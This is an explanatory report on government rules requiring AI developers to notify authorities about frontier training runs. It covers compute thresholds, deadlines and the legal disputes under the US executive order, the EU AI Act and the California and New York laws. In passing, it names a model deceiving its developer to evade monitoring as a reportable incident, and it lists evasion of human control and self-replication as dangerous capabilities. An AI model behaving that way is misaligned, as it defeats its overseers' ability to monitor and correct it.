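# Government-mandated notifications about frontier AI training runs: triggers, contents, deadlines and use

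## What these notifications are and where they stand

A training-run notification is a report that a law or government order requires an AI developer to make about the training of a very powerful model. Few governments have required one. The United States did so under Executive Order 14110, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union has done so since August 2025, under its AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act usually come up in the same discussions, but their filings mainly concern the companies that build such models, their internal use of those models, releases, and accidents. Neither state law requires a developer to report a planned or ongoing training run.

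### What a training run is

A frontier AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. They start at more or less random values. A computer then runs the model on a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. The first and usually largest stage, pre-training, gives the model a general command of language, code and facts. Post-training covers the later tuning, including reinforcement learning, which scores what the model does and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

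Regulators measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to make the model. The total is called training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use this measure because it is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold accounts for both, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also concedes in the guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

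The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for a training run, and separately covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, at full speed, would take a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to complete a run at the threshold. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the run would take 29 days. There is therefore time for a report to arrive during the run, and usually a longer period of preparation before it.

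### Why governments want to hear of one

Runs of this size need a data centre full of specialised chips, which few companies can afford, so a regulator can follow the most advanced models by dealing with a small number of firms. The California legislature gave this reason in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It wrote that the state should track the frontier of the research while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks later, and that the state may then need further laws.

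The expense also makes a run foreseeable. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity well ahead, so it decides early roughly how much compute the model will use. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the EU framework as saying that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Advance notice is practicable because the developer can report a coming run from its own budget, before there is any model to examine.

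Developers cannot tell from the budget what a model will be able to do. They find out by testing it during and after training, and some abilities come as a surprise. An agency that first hears of a model on the day of its release has had no time to prepare if the model turns out to be good at, say, finding holes in software, and a thief may have copied the weights by then. But a filing made before training cannot contain test results, though it can give the size of the run, its timing, and the security around it. The executive order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis", so that plans and security measures would come first and the results of red-team tests (attempts by testers to draw harmful behaviour out of the model) would follow. The two state legislatures instead tied their filings to points at which a developer has something to assess.

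Large developers already publish a good deal. The California legislature's reason for requiring disclosure anyway was that, although the major companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. That reason supports a common reporting standard but does not in itself support a duty to notify the government before a training run, and SB 53 contains no such duty.

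### The moments at which a filing can fall due

Developers may have to file while a training run is still being planned. The executive order covered "any ongoing or planned activities" in training the models within its scope. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the EU deadline at two weeks after a model meets the condition for classification "or it becomes known that it will be met". If a developer has already allotted the compute, that deadline can pass before training begins.

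The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. In California, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much. A company can therefore come under the law when it starts a run, but it doesn't have to report the start to the state.

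A model that finishes pre-training below a compute threshold can cross it months later, during a long course of reinforcement learning, because the EU and both states count compute cumulatively. The two state laws expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. If the provider had not foreseen the crossing, the EU's two-week notification period starts when the model crosses the threshold.

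Some notifications cover internal use, in which a company may set a finished model to work on its own code and research before any outsider has access to it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding year, must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. New York will collect the same summaries, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the current deadline there at 30 days after the end of each quarter. Since New York will at least receive the company's own summary of the dangers, the remark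 in Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* that the RAISE Act "won't plug the hole on unreleased models" is too strong for models in internal use. It is fair for models still in training, and for what the public will learn.

A developer in California must post a transparency report on its own website before or when it releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Giving an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as release. The developer does not file this report with any agency, although officials can read it like anyone else.

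An incident can occur at any point in the sequence. Both states require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. One is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU also requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. In a state where developers don't have to announce training runs, an incident report could be the first filing from which officials learn that a particular model exists.

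### Notification, registration and licence

Notification is a duty to tell an authority something, with no need to wait for its consent. For example, drivers who move house must give the vehicle office their new address, but the office has no say in the move. Registration is a duty to be on an authority's list, sometimes as a condition of operating. A car must be on the vehicle register before it goes on the road, and the office enters any car whose papers are in order. A licence is a permission that the authority can refuse, restrict or withdraw. Someone who fails the driving test may not drive, even in a registered car.

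The reports under the executive order were notifications, and so is the EU notice, which providers send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. In the notice, a provider can argue that its model does not present systemic risk (in the AI Act, the kind of risk specific to the most advanced models) even though it is over the threshold. The Commission can reject the argument. Its decision determines which duties apply to the model, but Article 52 gives it no power to forbid the training. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk. The list resembles a register, but being on it is not a permission, and the Commission can add a model on its own initiative.

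New York requires registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. Since the condition covers development, it applies even if the company never releases the model. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contact persons. The section does not list training runs among the things to disclose, but it requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", which might let the office ask for more. The scheme differs from a licence because the section sets out no ground on which the office could reject a complete statement.

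None of the four regimes licenses training, and US federal policy has since moved away from compulsory notice as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the cybersecurity provisions of Executive Order 14409 of 2026 as an expansion of voluntary oversight without licensing or preclearance. Developers may show the government a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order states that the relevant section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

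### The four regimes and their dates

A filing's usefulness to a government depends on what the developer must disclose, when it must disclose it, and what the recipient can do with the information. A filing can be strong on one of these and weak on another. New York's statement will list anyone who owns 5 per cent of a privately held developer, but not the start date of the developer's next training run. An EU notice can arrive before training starts, when the Commission can learn little from it about what the model will be able to do. An agency may also receive complete information in time and still have no power to act on it.

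The table shows the legal position in late November 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that EU enforcement started a year after the duties took effect. During that first year, the Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) covers the opening of New York's portal, and a report by The Paypers covers the start of SB 53.

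| Regime | Dates | Who receives the filing | Does it cover a run still planned? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to collect the reports | Yes, "ongoing or planned" training | Federal Register; Congressional Research Service |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, once the provider knows that the model will meet the condition | European Commission |
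| SB 53 (California) | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | No | AGORA; The Paypers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Registration portal opened 10 November 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | No; the developer registers itself, not its runs | Infobae; New York State Senate |

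Between 20 January and 2 August 2025, none of the four notification requirements was in force. Since then, the EU requirement has been the only one of the four that can give a government advance notice of a training run. The Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines less than four months ago.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with the legislature, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A third state, Illinois, follows at the beginning of 2027 with SB 315, which The Paypers describes as similar to California's law, with independent safety audits added.

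## Which training runs must be reported

All four regimes use training compute to determine which models they cover. The thresholds range from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, and the effects of crossing one differ by regime.

| Regime | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | The company reports the run |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The company reports the run |
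| Executive Order 14110 | A computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | The holder reports the cluster |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission regards the model as general-purpose; no notice is due |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider notifies the Commission |
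| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The company is a frontier developer, with duties on releases and incidents; it does not report the run |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The same, plus group revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding year | The company also files summaries about internal use and, in New York, registers |

The executive order's figures were defaults, to apply until the Department of Commerce defined its own technical conditions. The lower figure was for models trained on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins. Such a model can help someone design a pathogen even if it is far smaller than a general language model. The cluster test applied to machines in a single data centre connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this test concerns possession of computing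 infrastructure, which the owner may use to run finished models as well as to train new ones. A company could therefore have had to report a cluster even if nobody was using it for training.

The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute only as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose, even at 10^24. Article 51 of the EU's *AI Act* sets the threshold that matters for notification, 10^25. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, though the provider may try to rebut this.

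The revenue test in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as a large frontier developer. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

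### What counts towards the total

The EU has the most detailed rules on which computations developers should add up. The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including post-training. If a developer builds a model by merging the weights of older ones, the compute that went into those weights counts too. Purely diagnostic work, such as testing for dangerous abilities, does not count, and neither do experiments that only teach the staff something. A developer can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

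Compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

The Commission treats distillation more leniently. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger "parent" model. The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the new model. Suppose that a developer trains a model of 5 × 10^10 weights on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes and generates), which takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A parent with 4 × 10^11 weights generated a tenth of those tokens, which adds about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 5.7 × 10^24, well under the threshold, even if the parent itself took 10^26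 to train. But if the developer kept only one in ten of the parent's samples, generating them takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even without the compute used to train the small model. The rule thus depends on how the developer transferred the parent's abilities, which has no obvious connection with how dangerous the new model is.

The state laws have a much shorter list of the training stages that count. New York's definition, whose wording follows California's, covers the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data or distillation. The executive order did not list any stages.

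The European Commission regards a company that modifies another developer's released model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must also send a notice. For an original trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 3.2 × 10^25. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the statutory threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify this model would therefore have to notify the Commission only if it could not find out or estimate the original compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach either cutoff at present and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

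New York's law is less clear about a model that one company trains to 9 × 10^25 and another trains further with 2 × 10^25. The combined total exceeds 10^26, and the definition of a frontier model includes the original run in that total. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, and neither company has. The text can therefore be read as covering this case or not.

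### Two ways of estimating compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The European Commission accepts both methods, and any other that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure.

For a large language model of the usual design, the estimate from the architecture is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per weight and token. Data that the developer uses more than once count each time: the Commission's own examples include a model that went through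 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. For a model that uses only some of them at a time, engineers normally enter the number in use.

Take a planned model with 4 × 10^11 weights and 4 × 10^13 tokens. Pre-training will require

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This figure of 9.6 × 10^25 is almost ten times the EU threshold but just under the American ones. If the developer then spends 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.11 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model in California and New York. The Commission would accept an estimate with a 30 per cent margin of error, but 30 per cent of 9.6 × 10^25 is 2.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the compute used for reinforcement learning. Such an estimate could not establish whether the model is above or below 10^26.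 New York's definition does not specify a method for estimating compute or an acceptable margin of error.

The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips N, the running time L in seconds, each chip's peak speed H and the average share U of that speed which the developer achieves:

C = N × L × H × U

A cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, delivers 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A training run on this cluster passes 10^25 FLOP after about 6 days and 10^26 after about 58, and reaches about 2.1 × 10^26 if it lasts 120 days. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

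In the same example, the 50,000 chips have a peak speed of 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, half the executive order's threshold for clusters. A company planning the 120-day run would have had to report the run but not the cluster. The two tests could give different results because a slower cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

### Compute as a first filter

Whether a regulator should rely on compute depends on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with safety measures chosen on the basis of later tests. They rely on "scaling laws", the observation that a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute grows. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and more able models can do more harm in the wrong hands. They also value compute because the figure is available early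 and linked to cost, and because a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets.

Some models trained with high compute are harmless, and some trained with low compute are dangerous. Direct tests of a model's abilities, or estimates of its risk, would identify dangerous models more accurately, but they can't be done until there is a model to test, so compute is hard to replace as a trigger for advance notice of a run. A compute trigger is less necessary in the state laws than it was in the executive order, because the state laws tie their filings to later events.

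A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. In a hypothetical case where the compute needed halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, far below the state thresholds. After a fourth year, it would fall below the EU's threshold as well. Heim and Koessler expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust, but they add that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, whereas evidence that models at the present level pose little risk, or a growing number of small firms above the threshold, would be a reason to raise it.

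Post-training is a harder problem for their account. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training, because the scaling laws described pre-training, fine-tuning usually took much less compute, and developers tune the same model too often to measure it again each time. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

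Developers have since put much more into post-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind published models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If that is right, a newer and generally stronger model can rank below an older one on the measure regulators use. Compute can still serve as a filter, because both models were very large, but the finding is evidence against treating small differences in compute as differences in risk.

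Heim has since changed his position. He co-wrote a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), which recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updates of the weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now use more compute while answering, which no training threshold measures. Heim and his colleagues write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They still consider compute the best measure available before deployment, but they advise regulators to stop using the threshold to track a fixed level of ability and to use it instead to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

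### How many models will cross the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold that covers only 10 or 20 models will soon cover more. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. To project future counts, they assumed that total AI compute would grow at a median rate of 4.1 times a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, and that this share would be divided among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023.

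| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of notices could differ from these figures, because some of the models will be available only in China and some may not count as general-purpose. The median is probably too low, since the data cover only models that Epoch classes as notable. One provider can release many models, so the number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models. The general trend is still fairly certain, because it follows from the growth of the industry's computing power.

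Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It includes a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, close to the number Erben and colleagues want. But it would be awkward as a trigger for advance notice, because a company planning a run would have to know the size of its rivals' largest run, which they often keep secret. The authority would therefore need to publish a figure at regular intervals.

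The growth in numbers is a particular problem for the EU because its law is meant for the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the leading models. The remedies they listed included a new threshold, a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, and criteria based on capability.

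The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation from Parliament. Under Article 51 it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission itself judges when that is. A review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note seen by MLex. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 through November 2026. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American figure and sharply reduce the number of notices, but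 the Commission would no longer be notified of runs of the size that was at the frontier when the Act passed.

### Revenue and regulation by developer

The state laws impose their heavier duties only on companies with high revenue. This test is easy to apply because companies already calculate their revenue, and it spares those that could hardly afford a compliance department. But a young company can spend investors' money on training long before it sells much. In the example above, 50,000 chips pass 10^26 operations after about 70 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs 2 dollars per hour, the run costs about 140 million dollars, which a well-funded start-up with no product could afford. In either state, the start-up would have only the duties on releases and incidents until the year after its revenue passed 500 million dollars.

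Regulation could instead select developers by a test such as annual spending on AI research or on compute. That would catch the start-up and avoid several of the problems that Erben and colleagues associate with a "model-focused" approach, such as deciding whether one of a company's frequent updates is a new model or a modified version of the last one. A distilled model would be covered because of who made it, regardless of how much compute its own training used. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* argues that the EU's thresholds risk tying the law to particular technologies and business models, which is another reason to look beyond compute. But a spending test would cover a rich company's harmless models along with its dangerous ones, and it would miss a small group that found a much cheaper way to train.

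A developer test also cannot replace a compute threshold when the aim is notice of individual runs. The test identifies which companies must file, but large developers run many experiments, most of them small. An authority that wants to know about the important runs before they finish still has to tell companies which ones to report.

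## The 2023 US executive order's reports on planned and ongoing training

Executive Order 14110 was the first of the four measures to provide for notice of individual training runs. In section 4.2, President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The section did not itself bind any company, so companies' duties depended on what Commerce did next. Commerce issued one survey and proposed one rule before President Trump revoked the order.

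### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

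Since developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, the order covered companies that were developing a *potential* dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one, and it used compute thresholds to decide which models those were. The companies had to report on

- any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce such models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
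- who owned the weights and who possessed them, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as mitigations that improved those results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another agency in the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. This part of the order did not require them to run such tests.

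Any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Officials could have used these reports to check developers' reports on training runs, since a large cluster with no reported run would have been a reason to ask questions.

A separate part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. This part relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Mobile World Live reported that Commerce had drafted a rule to implement it.

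### An order, a survey and a proposed rule

BIS issued a survey in January 2024 and did not propose a rule until September, but accounts of the order often merge these separate steps. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* carried a press report in January 2024 that described a "rule" that could take effect within a week.

| Step | Date | Addressee | Requirement |
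|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2(a) of the order | 30 October 2023 | The Secretary of Commerce | Require reports from developers and cluster owners within 90 days |
| BIS survey | 26 January 2024 | Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models | Answer BIS's questions |
| Proposed BIS rule | Published 11 September 2024, with comments due by 11 October | Every US developer or cluster owner above the thresholds | Notify BIS each quarter, then answer its questions |

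BIS issued a mandatory survey two days before the 90-day deadline. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), confirms that BIS collected information this way. BIS could survey only companies it already knew of, whereas the rule would have required companies to report on their own initiative, including any unknown to BIS.

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its reporting rule, the only collection it mentioned was a "pilot survey" (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). A company that answered the survey in early 2024 and planned a new training run that summer may have had no occasion to report the run.

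Neither the announcement nor the proposed rule names the recipients or reproduces the questions. The best clues to the questions come from comments by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group whose members include AI developers. BIS had apparently asked about much more than the size and timing of runs. SIIA complained that the survey focused too much on whether a company would "pause" development, when it was often more useful to ask whether the right safeguards were in place. It also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators are rarely in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release, and it warned that the survey's performance benchmarks would quickly become outdated.

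### The Defense Production Act and the objections to using it

The legal basis for the developers' and cluster owners' reports was the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in 1950 to expand American industry for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains that Title I of the 1950 Act lets the President make companies accept and prioritize federal contracts, and Title III lets him support production with loans, purchases and subsidies. The order used a milder power in section 705, part of Title VII, which lets the President obtain information from any person as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

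The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which exercises this power for the President, regularly surveys industries. Most of its questionnaires ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. For instance, BIS used section 705 to find out how much important US industries depend on older types of chips from Chinese manufacturers.

BIS justified putting reports on AI training in the same category by arguing in the proposed rule that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, to decide whether to stimulate more development. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* took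 this as a hint of possible government funding. BIS wanted safety results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used the models to develop weapons.

Critics attacked the legal basis for the reporting requirement before BIS had sent out any questionnaires. Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. This objection is weak because the Defense Production Act also covers defence needs in peacetime. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the requirement a violation of developers' privacy and property rights.

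Mehra (2025) argued in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief, that Congress had limited "national defense" in the Defense Production Act to listed programmes, such as military production, energy production and protecting critical infrastructure. She said presidents had mostly used the Act to secure physical goods, from minerals in the 1950s to vaccines and ventilators in the pandemic. In her view, President Biden was using it to collect information for broad social aims, including labelling AI content and preventing discrimination.

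The last part of this argument depends on quotations from the order's opening sections, which state its overall aims. Section 4.2 has a narrower stated purpose, which is to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The Act's history with physical goods also matters mainly for the powers in Titles I and III, since surveys produce only information. But Mehra's point about the scope of the Act is harder to answer. The Washington Times (2024) reported similar testimony by Neil Chilson, who told a House hearing that the order would let the government surveil an industry for risks unrelated to production. A model's ability to help an amateur make a pathogen has little to do with the industry's capacity to supply the armed forces. BIS needed its argument about preparing for hostile use to connect the two, and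 a court might have found the connection too weak.

No court appears to have decided the question. On the day BIS issued the survey, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, sued for records explaining why the administration had invoked the Act. The suit, described in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), did not challenge the reports themselves.

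The order's use of the Defense Production Act still matters as a precedent. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged that President Biden's order made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. He also considered the order's reporting requirements far more modest than the compulsion under Title I that Hegseth was probably threatening.

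### How the proposed rule would have worked

The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It covered universities and other non-profit bodies as well as businesses, but not a Chinese company training in China.

A covered person would have had to notify BIS by email if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or planned to within six months, or if it was acquiring or planning to acquire a large cluster. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April notice, for example, would have had to include everything planned up to 15 October. Because these six-month periods overlapped, a run planned well ahead would normally have appeared in two notices before it began.

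The first notice only had to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions on the order's three subjects, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could repeat the request until it was satisfied. If BIS only wanted clarification, the company had seven days and could ask for more time. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

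BIS also proposed to ask for other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. When it introduced the rule, BIS listed this as something section 4.2 requires, but the order contains only the three subjects. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost anything in a developer's work that related to security.

Suppose a company plans to start a 120-day run on 1 May, using the 50,000 chips of the earlier example. If it has made this plan by 15 January, when a regular notice is due, BIS learns of the run 106 days before it starts. If BIS sends its questions the same day, the answers are due on 14 February, which leaves two and a half months to study the company's security measures before training begins. If the company instead decides on 20 April to start on 1 May, its next regular notice is due on 15 July. By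 then the run has lasted 75 days, and it passed 10^26 operations more than two weeks earlier. The answers to BIS's questions are due in mid-August at the earliest, about two weeks before the run ends. A company can rarely assemble so many chips so quickly, although one that already owns them could switch them to a new project.

The wording left unclear whether training in several stages counted as one run or several. The order's threshold applied to a *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule's applied to a *training run* of that size. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, and gave both pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. A company that spent 9.6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, both below the threshold, and BIS could have answered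 that they were one process. Models trained mainly on biological data were to have a separate survey.

A company that stopped all such activity would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, and could then have stopped filing until it had something new to report. BIS apparently wanted companies to keep reporting between large training runs.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The low end was zero because BIS assessed that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two working weeks for one employee per quarterly report. For five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

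### What the commenters wanted changed

The main trade associations accepted reporting but wanted it to be less frequent. SIIA suggested one or two reports a year. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) suggested the same and asked for 60 days rather than 30 to answer BIS's questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only one report a year. All three thought BIS had underestimated the work. According to the Chamber, a company would have to coordinate its lawyers and the staff who run its computers, build and test its models, and forecast customer demand.

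BIS may well have underestimated the work, but even ten times its estimate, 3,330 hours a year, would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at companies that spend more than $100 million on a single run. Less frequent reports would also have defeated much of the rule's purpose. If reports were due twice a year, a company that decided on a 120-day run just after filing one could finish the run before the next was due. Annual reports with a six-month outlook would leave half of every year outside the forecast.

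The associations had a better case on repeated reports. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to describe the same cluster again every quarter while it remained in use. BIS had written in its introduction to the proposed rule that a company with no changes could just say so, but the regulation's text provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activity. CCIA suggested a brief confirmation that the cluster was still operating, and BIS would have lost nothing by accepting it.

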